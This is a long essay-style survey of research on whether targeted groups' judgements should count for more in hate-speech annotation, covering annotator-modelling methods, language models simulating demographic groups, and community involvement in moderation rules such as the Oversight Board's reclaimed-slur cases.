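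They also ask researchers to choose a point between "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's view counts equally, and "expert-driven" labelling, in which only informed views count. Lived experience can be a form of expertise. This is close to what Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend, and Zeerak Talat co-wrote both papers. Gavin Abercrombie co-wrote both *Subjective Isms* and *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field. The remaining dispute is whether removing mistakes and ignorance would leave a single correct answer.

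Disagreement alone can't settle whether the targeted group's judgement should count for more. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which specialists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25, but few people would conclude from this that the severity of a cancer is a matter of opinion.

Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, argue that emotions can give oppressed people knowledge about how oppression works. A Black employee may feel annoyed when a colleague praises her English before she has worked out what the praise assumes. Her annoyance is evidence that something is wrong with the remark, though it isn't what makes the remark racist. This supports recording both offence and isms, while keeping them distinct.

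Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean*, argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A sincere label may reflect how tired, hungry or worried the annotator was, and researchers who preserve it as a perspective may be preserving the effects of bad working conditions. He also objects that collecting more varied opinions does nothing about the low pay and repetitive work of annotation. He would rather have better-paid people study whole collections of text, such as everything a habitual abuser has posted, than have workers label one post after another.

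Fleisig and colleagues share the concern about quality and suggest removing annotators who contradict themselves rather than those who disagree with the majority. That would catch careless work but not consistent prejudice. Valette's complaint about truth is also weaker when a researcher only wants to know how people react, since a sincere answer is then what the researcher needs.

### Collecting views or applying a rule

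Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should decide in advance which of two tasks they are giving annotators. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply someone else's rule and set their own opinions aside.

Suppose 8 of 20 annotators label the statement "Women need to be protected" sexist. If the developer asked, "Do you personally find this sexist?", the result is that 40% of them do. Their disagreement is part of that result and doesn't need correcting. The developer could report women's and men's answers separately, or survey only women if their view is the one that matters.

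If the developer instead asks whether the statement breaks a rule against "presenting one sex as less capable than the other", the same split is a sign of error. Either some annotators have misapplied the rule, or the rule is unclear about whether needing protection implies being less capable. The developer should retrain the annotators or rewrite the rule until they agree.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter by giving 200 tweets from the 2017 dataset to three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters:

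| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators who were given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal views, and the disagreements within each group tended to be about the same tweets. This suggests that a brief definition does not stop people from relying on their own opinions. A dataset built that way does not properly survey opinions or reflect a consistently applied rule.

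The high kappa shows that annotators can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right. Twenty people could agree just as well when applying a rule that ignored every insult to women. Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing them.

The distinction also helps show where each argument for the target group applies. Content moderation usually calls for prescriptive annotation, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) observes, because a platform must enforce one policy. The harm-based and democratic arguments then concern who writes the policy. Once the policy exists, members of the target group deserve extra weight in applying it only if they do so more accurately than others, for instance by recognising a coded insult that it prohibits. In a descriptive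 survey, the researcher must first decide whose views to describe.

Cercas Curry and colleagues object that even Röttger and colleagues' framework treats abuse as inherently subjective, because it lets the developer choose which belief to encode. They think there are social norms to discover. A developer could still use prescriptive annotation to apply those norms, so the objection is mainly to the justification for the method.

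### Whose judgement is the group's?

Members of a group often disagree, so giving extra weight to "the group" may only repeat the problem of majority voting within it. Suppose six of ten gay annotators want a platform to remove a reclaimed slur and the other four use it every day. If the developer combines their answers into one group verdict, the four annotators' view is lost, just as a minority's view is lost on a mixed panel. Weighting each member's label separately would at least preserve the split, but the platform would still have to decide what to do. The validity argument also has little force when the group has no shared judgement for a label to match.

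The group members whom developers consult may also be untypical of the group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recalls a journalist who offered him a story because he is Black and she is not. The story was about a poor neighbourhood, and neither of them had grown up in one. Táíwò, a philosophy professor, argues that he was in a position to receive the offer because of the same advantages that made him unlike the people in the story. He calls the broader problem elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda and resources. The concern clearly applies to annotators recruited through professional networks, like those in the study of three reclaimed slurs.

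Táíwò accepts that deferring to such people is often better than ignoring the group altogether, but he prefers the approach that residents took in Flint, Michigan. In 2014, they noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. A state agency insisted that the water was safe. The residents worked with scientists who had laboratories, distributed test kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. They knew where to look, and the tests gave others a reason to believe them without deferring to them. Developers could similarly ask a wide range of group members which harms existing labels miss, then work with them to check how common those harms are.

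Giving the targeted group's judgement more weight can also mean more work for its members. If a group makes up 10% of the population and supplies half the labels, its members do nine times as much labelling per person as everyone else, much of it on abuse aimed at them. Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting such data may unfairly burden the group if it does not get a correspondingly better service. Giving more weight to a smaller number of labels would reduce the work, but the result would then depend on fewer people.

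### When groups want different things

Two groups that both face abuse may disagree about the same post. For example, a gay man might write, "Everyone raised in that religion ends up hating people like me." Followers of the religion may see a demeaning generalisation, other gay men may see an honest account of how people have treated them, and gay believers may see both.

Experience of one kind of abuse does not automatically make someone a good judge of another. Giorgi and colleagues found that transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while nonbinary annotators tended to underestimate hate against straight people. These findings are averages over many comments, so they do not show how often two groups disagree about a single comment.

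The four arguments lead to different answers about the gay man's post. The epistemic argument implies that believers are the better judges of whether it repeats a familiar slander, and gay men of whether it describes a common experience. The validity argument implies that a developer should use two labels, one for harm to believers and another for harm to gay people. The democratic argument gives both groups an equal say in the rule, and the harm-based argument requires someone to compare what each would lose. Two labels would describe the conflict accurately, but the platform still needs a rule for whether to leave the post up or take it down, and neither group can fairly set that rule alone.

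### Everyone else's freedom to speak

Removing a post also affects its author and the people who wanted to read it. Anderson and Barnes discuss the slogan "Arabs out of France", which could count as hate speech because it creates a hostile environment, and then ask about "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which has roughly the same content in milder words. An Arab resident may hear the same threat in both, while other readers may take the milder sentence as a view about immigration that any voter is entitled to hold. If the residents' labels alone decided what stayed up, one side of a political dispute could limit what the other side said.

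Some annotators may already be trying to prevent this. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) lists how much people value free speech among the things that may affect what they consider hate speech. So an annotator who labels the milder sentence "not hateful" may recognise the hostility but oppose removing the sentence. The label alone doesn't show whether that happened or the annotator failed to see the harm.

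Cercas Curry and colleagues reply that identifying discrimination does not settle whether a platform should remove it. A targeted group could take the lead in deciding whether a sentence demeans its members, while a separate rule determined what the platform did about it. This is a good answer if the two decisions are separate. On a website that automatically rejects every comment above a certain score, whoever controls the label also controls what other people may say. That site would need to let speakers and readers outside the group help decide which labels lead to removal, and give authors a way to appeal.

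## Do labels from the targeted group make better classifiers?

A developer who decides to give the targeted group more say still has to turn its members' labels into a classifier. Suppose ten people label a post. Eight are out-group annotators, and two of them call it toxic. The other two belong to the target group, and both call it toxic. If every vote counts equally, the toxic share is 4 out of 10, or 0.40, and the post goes into the training data as acceptable. If the developer averages each group separately and then gives the two groups equal weight, the result is different:

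(2/8 + 2/2) / 2 = (0.25 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.625

The label flips to "toxic" although nobody has changed their answer, because each in-group annotator now counts as much as four outsiders. The label therefore depends heavily on two people. If one of them had disagreed, the weighted score would have been 0.375 and the label would have flipped back, whereas the equal-vote share would only have fallen from 0.40 to 0.30. If everyone's answers are equally noisy, ten votes weighted this way are about as reliable as 6.4 equally weighted ones.

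Many posts in existing datasets have no in-group annotator, so there are no in-group labels to reweight. Researchers have therefore built models that predict how particular annotators would label posts they never saw.

### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. A shared language model, BERT, converts a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a predicted label. During training, the system compares its predictions only with labels that people gave, so each annotator's layer learns from the posts that person labelled, while BERT learns from all the posts. For a new post, the system predicts every annotator's label and takes the majority.

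The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. It has 18 annotators and about three labels per post. The scores, out of 100, show how well each model predicted the majority label:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| One output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The new model did better because it raised fewer false alarms, many of them on posts that contained slurs or named social groups. But it missed 40% of the posts that a majority had called hateful, while the older method missed 31%. On a second dataset, it did better for two emotions and worse for four.

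Keeping the outputs separate also helps identify difficult posts. The predicted disagreement between annotators matched their real disagreement better than the usual measures of a classifier's confidence did, and it was much higher on average when the majority prediction was wrong. A platform could send posts with high predicted disagreement to a human moderator.

None of this gave the target group more influence, because Davani and colleagues combined the outputs by majority vote and scored the result mainly against the majority vote of the real labels. A developer who knew each annotator's identity could reweight the outputs as in the ten-person example, but some target groups might have no members among only 18 annotators.

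The method also needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, but crowd workers often label only about 20, which Zhang and Çöltekin consider too few. In their hate-speech test, separate outputs still predicted individual answers better than a model trained on majority labels, which had an F1 score of only 0.42. As a compromise, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes modelling clusters of annotators who tend to agree, because a cluster provides more labels to learn from than a single person does.

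### Predicting the target group's rating

The method in *When the Majority is Wrong* is aimed directly at the targeted group. It uses a dataset in which five annotators rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and it works in three steps:

1. A version of GPT-2, trained on posts from Social Bias Frames, reads the comment and names the group or groups it targets.
2. The system searches the annotators' profiles for members of those groups.
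3. A second model reads the comment with a description of each member and predicts that person's rating.

The descriptions cover demographics and survey answers, such as whether the person has been a target of toxic comments. Averaging the predicted ratings gives an estimate of the target group's view.

On average, the estimate was 0.59 points off the target group members' actual average rating, compared with 0.76 points for a model that saw only the text. But each comment had only five annotators in total, so the "group" was often very small.

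The system's first step, identifying which groups a comment targets, was a weak point. When it identifies the wrong group, it then predicts the judgement of the wrong people. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least one right group for 81%. It most often missed groups targeted for their race.

Some of the improvement may have come from the system recognising individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the profiles fitted more than one annotator, and the researchers tested the system on new comments, not new annotators. A detailed profile could therefore work like an ID number, as Orlikowski and colleagues found with other datasets. Adding ID numbers made the predictions worse, but the researchers suspect this was because their language model made poor use of numbers.

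Knowing only the annotator's race did not help a model predict individual ratings from the text. Its average error was 0.88 points, the same as that of a model given only the text. Adding two survey answers, about social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, reduced the error to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographic questions. Developers could therefore predict ratings while asking fewer intrusive questions, but to predict the target group's ratings, they would still need to know who belongs to it.

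The researchers recommend using the system to help collect labels from group members, not to replace those labels. It could flag comments on which the group probably disagrees with the majority, so that a developer can ask more group members to label them.

### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose the annotators by filling twelve seats on a simulated jury. The operator might ask for six women and six men, or for four Black women and eight people of any background.

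The underlying model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, much as a film recommendation service predicts your rating of a film from your past ratings and those of similar people. It uses the comment's text and what it has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to. To reach a verdict, the system randomly picks annotators who fit the jury's seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

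In the ten-person example, a jury with six in-group and six out-group members would again give an expected toxic share of 0.625. With four in-group members the share would be exactly 0.50, so a fifth in-group member would tip the decision. The software can search for the smallest change in membership that would reverse a decision, which Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury. This shows an operator how far a verdict depends on who is judging. The jury's makeup can also change with the topic, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women.

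Gordon and colleagues used the same dataset as *When the Majority is Wrong*. Their model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given the annotators' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81, so group information alone produced less than a third of the improvement. This fits the earlier evidence that demographics predict individual judgement poorly. The error fell more for Black annotators' ratings, from 1.12 to 0.65, than for those of White or Asian annotators.

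The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's usual panels and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Ten of the moderators said they had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments the original annotators had disagreed on more than usual.

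Some of those decisions might have changed even if the juries had matched the dataset's original mix, because the jury model and the standard classifier work differently. The changed decisions are also not necessarily better. Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They want operators to publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it.

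### Missed and amplified harm in ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* recruited members of the targeted group to label every post, rather than predicting missing votes. Its 2,520 original statements came from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written remarks that also supplied COBRA. GPT-4o wrote two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one harmless. After the implausible conversations were removed, 4,302 versions with context remained, which brought the total to 6,822 posts including the original statements.

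The posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. About 40,000 ratings came from 828 annotators in the United States. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each post's toxicity to the target group from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts. The researchers call harm that only the in-group sees "missed harm" and harm that only outsiders see "amplified harm". The control pool in the study of specialised rater pools missed harm in this way when it rated the "Jus' sayin'" comment. Amplified harm was more common for most groups, particularly women and LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people, and the two were closer to equal for Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

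Following the target group's labels would therefore often mean removing fewer posts, the opposite of what happened in the ten-person example. Six of the moderators in the jury study had expected their juries to label more comments toxic.

Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance, because each panel has only three people. If 40% of a population would call a post toxic, two random panels of three from that population will reach opposite majority verdicts about 46% of the time. If 20% would, the panels will disagree about 19% of the time. But chance alone should produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm, so the imbalance between them is better evidence of a real difference than the total.

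Adding a conversation changed some labels from harmless to toxic and others from toxic to harmless. The change to toxic was more common for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and the change to harmless was more common for the other five groups. Adding a conversation also reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

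In-group annotators judged about 85% of the conversations realistic. However, the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to make one conversation hostile, conspiratorial or discriminatory and the other free of hostility. Real threads are often less clear, so these results may not show how much ordinary context helps outsiders recognise harm.

### Where the 5.5-point gain came from

The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on the in-group labels and tested it on 669 other posts, again using in-group labels as the correct answers. The resulting model, LlamaCitizen-8B, was right 75.2% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten existing systems they tested, was right 69.7% of the time. LlamaCitizen led by 5.5 percentage points overall and by about 9 points on posts with a conversation. Perspective API scored 58.6%, slightly below the roughly 60% that a system would get by calling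 every post harmless.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of in-group labels, because the existing systems had not trained on this dataset at all. The researchers also trained the same Llama model on other labels, which is a fairer test:

| Training labels | Accuracy on in-group test labels |
|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3.1) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
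| In-group | 75.2% |

Training on outsiders' labels produced 8.0 of the 10.9 points that LlamaCitizen gained over the original model. Using in-group labels instead added the other 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. In-group labels beat mixed labels by only 0.3 points, or two posts, which could easily be chance. These results support including members of the target group among the annotators, but give little reason to exclude everyone else.

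LlamaCitizen and o4-mini also differed in the mix of mistakes they made, which accuracy does not show. LlamaCitizen's F1 score for toxic posts was 71.8, barely above o4-mini's 71.2. By a rough calculation from the published accuracy and F1 scores, LlamaCitizen raised about 75 fewer false alarms than o4-mini but caught about 40 fewer of the posts that in-group annotators had called toxic. That may be a good trade for a group whose harmless posts a platform keeps deleting. If missing a toxic post is twice as bad as a false alarm, though, o4-mini did slightly better.

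### When the test uses the same labels

The main problem is that in-group annotators supplied both LlamaCitizen's training labels and its test labels. Its higher score therefore shows that it predicts in-group labels better, not that it would reduce harm. If the researchers had tested against out-group labels, the model trained on out-group labels might well have scored highest. Neither result would show whose labels better identify harmful posts.

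The earlier methods have the same problem. Davani and colleagues mainly tested agreement with the majority, *When the Majority is Wrong* tested agreement with target-group members, and the jury study tested agreement with the jurors. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this field are descriptive rather than normative. They can show how closely a model matches each group's labels, but not which group it should follow.

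The circularity matters little if "toxic" simply describes how members of the group react. The test then needs only a new sample of members, preferably far more than three per post. But if a developer claims the classifier protects people from abuse or helps them stay in a conversation, the evidence has to include what happens to those people.

*ModelCitizens* includes tests on three other datasets, one of which checks whether a system follows Facebook's content policies. LlamaCitizen's F1 scores were 1.7 to 4.1 points higher than the original Llama's, which shows that it learned something useful beyond its own dataset. However, the correct answers in these tests were still labels, and the original Llama had no extra training. A model trained on outsiders' labels might have improved just as much.

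A platform could avoid the circularity of testing classifiers against one group's labels by running a randomised trial. It would train one classifier on in-group labels and another on pooled labels, then set their thresholds so that both hid the same share of posts. Otherwise, the stricter classifier could reduce people's exposure to abuse simply by hiding more. The platform would randomly assign users to the two classifiers and follow those who had volunteered their group membership in a survey. It could compare how many stopped posting, how many blocked or reported someone, how safe they said they felt, and how many of their harmless posts the classifier hid.

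The trial would need to measure more than one outcome, since people who are used to abuse may tolerate more of it before they leave. It would also have to be large. If 10% of target-group members normally left within three months and the better classifier cut this to 9%, the platform would need about 13,500 of them in each half of the trial to detect the difference reliably. The trial would need a separate measure of harm done through readers' attitudes to the group. Neither *ModelCitizens* nor the papers on the three earlier methods report a trial of this kind.

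### Can a language model stand in for group members?

Recruiting members of every targeted group is slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked language models to label posts as if they were members. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) describes a design in which a model labels posts about Muslims once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. The model may produce a stereotype of the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models misrepresented groups and made their members seem too alike.

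Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible answers with the answers that members of a group gave. Their similarity score is 1 when the two match exactly and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. Mistaking "not offensive" for "very offensive" lowers the score more than being one step off.

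Without any identity in the prompt, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Telling them whom to imitate made things worse for several groups. The table shows the results for instruction-tuned models, the kind that companies train to follow requests, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group named in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average rating | Change in the model's rating | Change in similarity to the group |
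|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, but the models acted as if women were more easily offended. For Black annotators, the models exaggerated a real difference. The largest drop in similarity, 0.087, came when the prompt described a Black woman.

Models without instruction tuning generally gave ratings closer to the group's when the prompt named the group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning causes the problem. However, the untuned models had overestimated offensiveness, and naming the group mostly lowered their ratings, so the ratings may have improved without capturing much about any particular group. All the models are well behind today's best. The larger ones predicted people's ratings better overall but improved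 no more than the smaller ones when the prompt named the group.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the best case for using models. They asked a model what percentage of women would find a comment toxic, rather than asking it to answer as a woman, and compared its estimate with the judgements of at least 50 women. Their dataset had 120 comments, which men and non-binary people also judged. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Models also estimated these percentages better than individual people did, including members of the group, who tended to underestimate how many others would object.

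This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few labels give only a very rough estimate of a group's opinion. If 40% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers will typically be off by about 24 percentage points. A model that is always off by that much is as accurate as the four women. It could replace a panel of three, but running it again would not help much because it would tend to repeat the same error. Asking more women would help, since the average of fifty women's answers would typically be off by only 7 points.

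The two studies are compatible because they set different tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that models did better when they estimated a population's split directly than when they simulated individuals. Results also depend on the group. Amin and colleagues got their clearest results for women, but in a separate dataset the model's error was larger for less common groups, such as Black annotators compared with White ones, and grew as they combined more characteristics. Most models were also worse than people at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently, and those are the comments for which a developer most needs the group's view.

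More reasoning did not reliably help. Models that reasoned before answering sometimes stopped estimating how many people would object and instead judged whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. This could make the estimates for non-binary people considerably worse.

Using simulated members would also make the evaluation more circular. If a model's estimates supplied both the training and test labels, a developer could build a classifier "aligned with" a group without any of its members checking it. Amin and colleagues recommend regular human audits and accept that some decisions need the affected people to take part, however accurate the estimates are. A developer could still use a model to find posts that probably divide a group, and spend a limited budget on asking its members about those. Some of the budget should go on randomly chosen posts, because the model would never select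 posts for which its estimates were confident but wrong.

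## Does involving targeted communities improve moderation rules?

In-group labels gave classifiers only a small advantage over mixed ones. But a platform that has a language model apply a written policy can also involve target groups in writing that policy. Whether this would improve the rules depends on what "improve" means. Its supporters may be hoping for any of four results:

- The rules cover harms that earlier rules missed.
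- Moderators wrongly remove fewer posts.
- Users see the rules and decisions as more legitimate.
- People suffer less harm.

A platform can improve moderation in one way without improving it in others. For example, a new rule against a coded insult covers more harm, but careless moderators will also use it to remove harmless posts.

### Writing rules with focus groups

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, developed a way for marginalised communities to help write rules for chatbots. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, compare such rules to a social media platform's content policies. They held eight online focus groups in the United States, two for each of four communities, with 44 participants in total. Twelve took part as women, 12 as Southeast Asians, 11 as African Americans and nine as Latinos. The process had four stages:

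1. Experts on abuse against each group listed typical themes, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the country illegally. The researchers had a language model generate conversations on these themes, then picked ambiguous ones.
2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again.
3. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules and merged similar ones. For example, the complaint that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental.
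4. Outside experts checked that the rules matched what the participants had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from a rural part of Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that after five years in industry, the engineer no longer counted as underprivileged. A participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and referred the engineer to someone who could. Comments like this led to rules about intellectual humility.

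The result was a set of 38 rules. Bergman and colleagues compared it with three sets by AI developers, for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories, and some rules fitted more than one. The table gives each category's share of the total, leaving out a small category about formal language:

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
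|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty about being an AI | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Consideration for the user | 15.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Deference to humanity | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
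| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |

### Different rules or different procedures?

The communities' rules put much more weight on impartiality and much less on avoiding harm, but the participants did not necessarily care less about harm. The researchers had left out the most toxic conversations to protect the participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against threats and abuse. *CALMA* (2025), which proposes another way to find out what communities want from language models, notes that STELA relied on samples chosen by researchers and on themes set in advance. Bergman and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the first group from each community which themes were missing and adding them for the second group.

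The procedure may also explain some of the differences. People who discuss particular replies will ask for better replies, while developers who start from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights will write broader principles. Bergman and colleagues ran no sessions with people outside the four communities, so they can't separate the effect of who took part from the effect of the procedure. The developers' rules date from 2022 and 2023 and may differ greatly from current ones.

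The participants' most specific rules are the most likely to cover harms that the developers' rules missed. Latino participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour. But a chatbot that followed one of the developers' sets of rules might already have avoided both. To find out, the researchers would have had to give each set to the same model and compare its replies.

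Unlike the Claude and Llama 2 sets, the communities' set contained no rules in the human rights category, which includes privacy. A developer that replaced its own rules with the communities' rules could therefore lose some protections while gaining others. Combining the two sets would avoid this, but the developer would have to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

### Labels that members vote on

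In STELA, participants commented and researchers wrote the rules. Blacksky, a Black-led social media community built on the same open protocol as Bluesky, gives its members more control. Lauwerends (2026) writes in *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* that members work with Blacksky's trust and safety team and vote on new moderation labels through a tool called the People's Assembly. The labels cover anti-Black harassment, digital misogynoir (online hostility towards Black women) and, more recently, digital blackface, which includes non-Black people posing as Black online or using images of Black people to express their own emotions. Kay Coghill, who studies digital misogynoir, reports in *Reflections from the Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford!* (2026) that this research helped shape Blacksky's moderation.

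Lauwerends argues that no mainstream platform has rules written specifically to protect Black users from anti-Black harassment or misogynoir. If so, Blacksky's labels cover harms that other platforms address only under general rules. It is harder to judge whether the labels have improved moderation in practice, because Lauwerends gives no figures for how many members vote, how often moderators apply each label or how often authors dispute one.

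Those figures would be especially useful for digital blackface, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a White user does anything wrong by posting a clip of a Black actor laughing. Such disagreements are less serious when a post is labelled than when it is removed. On Bluesky's protocol, people can choose which moderation services to follow and whether to hide posts with a particular label. Blacksky's members can therefore apply their own standard without deciding what everyone else may read.

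Organisations can also tell platforms about missed harms without writing the rules. CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, gives the example of the juice box emoji, which some users use as code for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. It cites an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, overlaid with the text "6 million" followed by the emoji. A moderator could recognise that video as antisemitic without knowing the code, but could easily miss the same emoji in a comment under a Jewish user's photo.

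### Three wrong decisions in five reviews

A rule that covers the right cases can still lead to wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) describes an example from Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, set up the Board as an independent body to review its moderation decisions.

In November 2021, an account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. In the caption, the user did not condone the words and explained that the aim was "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Meta's policy already allowed slurs that people used about themselves or in an empowering way, and slurs quoted to condemn them. Even so, the post went through this sequence:

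| Review | Reason for review | Moderator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report for nudity or sexual activity | Leave up |
| 2 | Report for sexual solicitation | Remove as hate speech |
| 3 | User's appeal | Restore |
| 4 | Report for hate speech | Remove |
| 5 | User's second appeal | Keep removed |

Meta restored the post only after an employee happened to notice the case and referred it to an internal team. The Board pointed out that employees are less likely to notice and refer posts in languages other than English or from groups with few members at Meta.

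All the moderators were fluent in Arabic, so the mistakes were not simply a failure to understand the words. The moderators may have lacked knowledge of queer Arab culture, but they may also have been rushed or have looked only at the pictures. Meta does not ask moderators to record their reasons, so neither Meta nor the Board could tell which explanation was right. It is therefore unclear whether more community involvement would have prevented the mistakes.

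The user also said that homophobic trolls reported the account's posts in large numbers. Repeated reports can get a harmless post removed even when individual moderators are fairly accurate. If each review has an independent 20% chance of wrongly removing a post, a post reviewed five times has a 67% chance of being removed at least once. Better guidance would lower the error rate of each review, but a platform could also limit how often it re-reviews a post it has already cleared.

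### What Meta changed

The Board concluded that Meta must regularly seek input from minorities targeted with slurs, country by country. However, none of its four formal recommendations included this. The Board asked Meta to translate its internal guidance into Arabic and to explain publicly how it creates, enforces and audits its lists of slurs.

In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, the company refused to translate the guidance but did publish the three explanations. It argued that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that translations of frequently updated rules could be late or unreliable. Regional teams collect at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before they propose it as a slur, and Meta checks each list once a year. It also asks civil society organisations which words should count as slurs, but does not say how often their answers change a list.

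Outsiders can learn more about the process from these explanations, but publishing them did not by itself change a rule. They also show that when a reviewer lacks context and no other exception applies, Meta tends to treat the post as a violation, a default that affects reclaimed slurs. Members of a targeted group might want the opposite default for some words, and they could be asked in a focus group.

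Meta has continued to make similar mistakes. Its *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025) describes a case the Board decided in April 2025. Meta had removed a drag performer's post over a reclaimed slur in the caption, then restored it once the Board raised the case. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* covers five more wrongful removals, including that of a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name contains a reclaimed caste slur. According to Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026), the Board ruled in April 2026 on a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbians' love stories. The post used "sapatão", a slur that the post's author said lesbians like her were reclaiming. Gay Sonoma quotes the Board as criticising Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception for such words.

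The cases show that the problem persists, but not whether it has become more or less common, because the Oversight Board picks a few cases from many appeals and Meta's total number of decisions about reclaimed slurs is unavailable. Better rules would also not fix some errors. In another case, the Board found that a reviewer had seen only one of several images in a post. Even a member of the target group might have misjudged the post from that image.

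### The Board's consultation on language models

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board welcomed the chance to reduce wrongful removals and spare human reviewers from disturbing material, but warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board also asked for regular audits of the systems' performance.

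The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on 1 October 2026 with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The consultation will lead to a report with guidance for the whole industry, not a ruling on a particular case. The Board does not appear to have published the report by early December.

The consultation's questions cover how platforms should prevent bias, test their systems and decide which posts go to human reviewers, but not specifically what part targeted groups should play. Members of these groups can send comments like anyone else, but few may do so. The case about reclaimed Arabic words attracted only three public comments, although the Board also held discussions with organisations that work on LGBTQ rights.

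### First Ask Then Act

Some wrongful removals begin with labels that do not fit how a community uses a word. In *Perspectives and Praxes for Socially Situated NLP*, a doctoral thesis at the universities of Genoa and Turin, Marra proposes consulting the community before designing the labels, an approach Marra calls First Ask Then Act.

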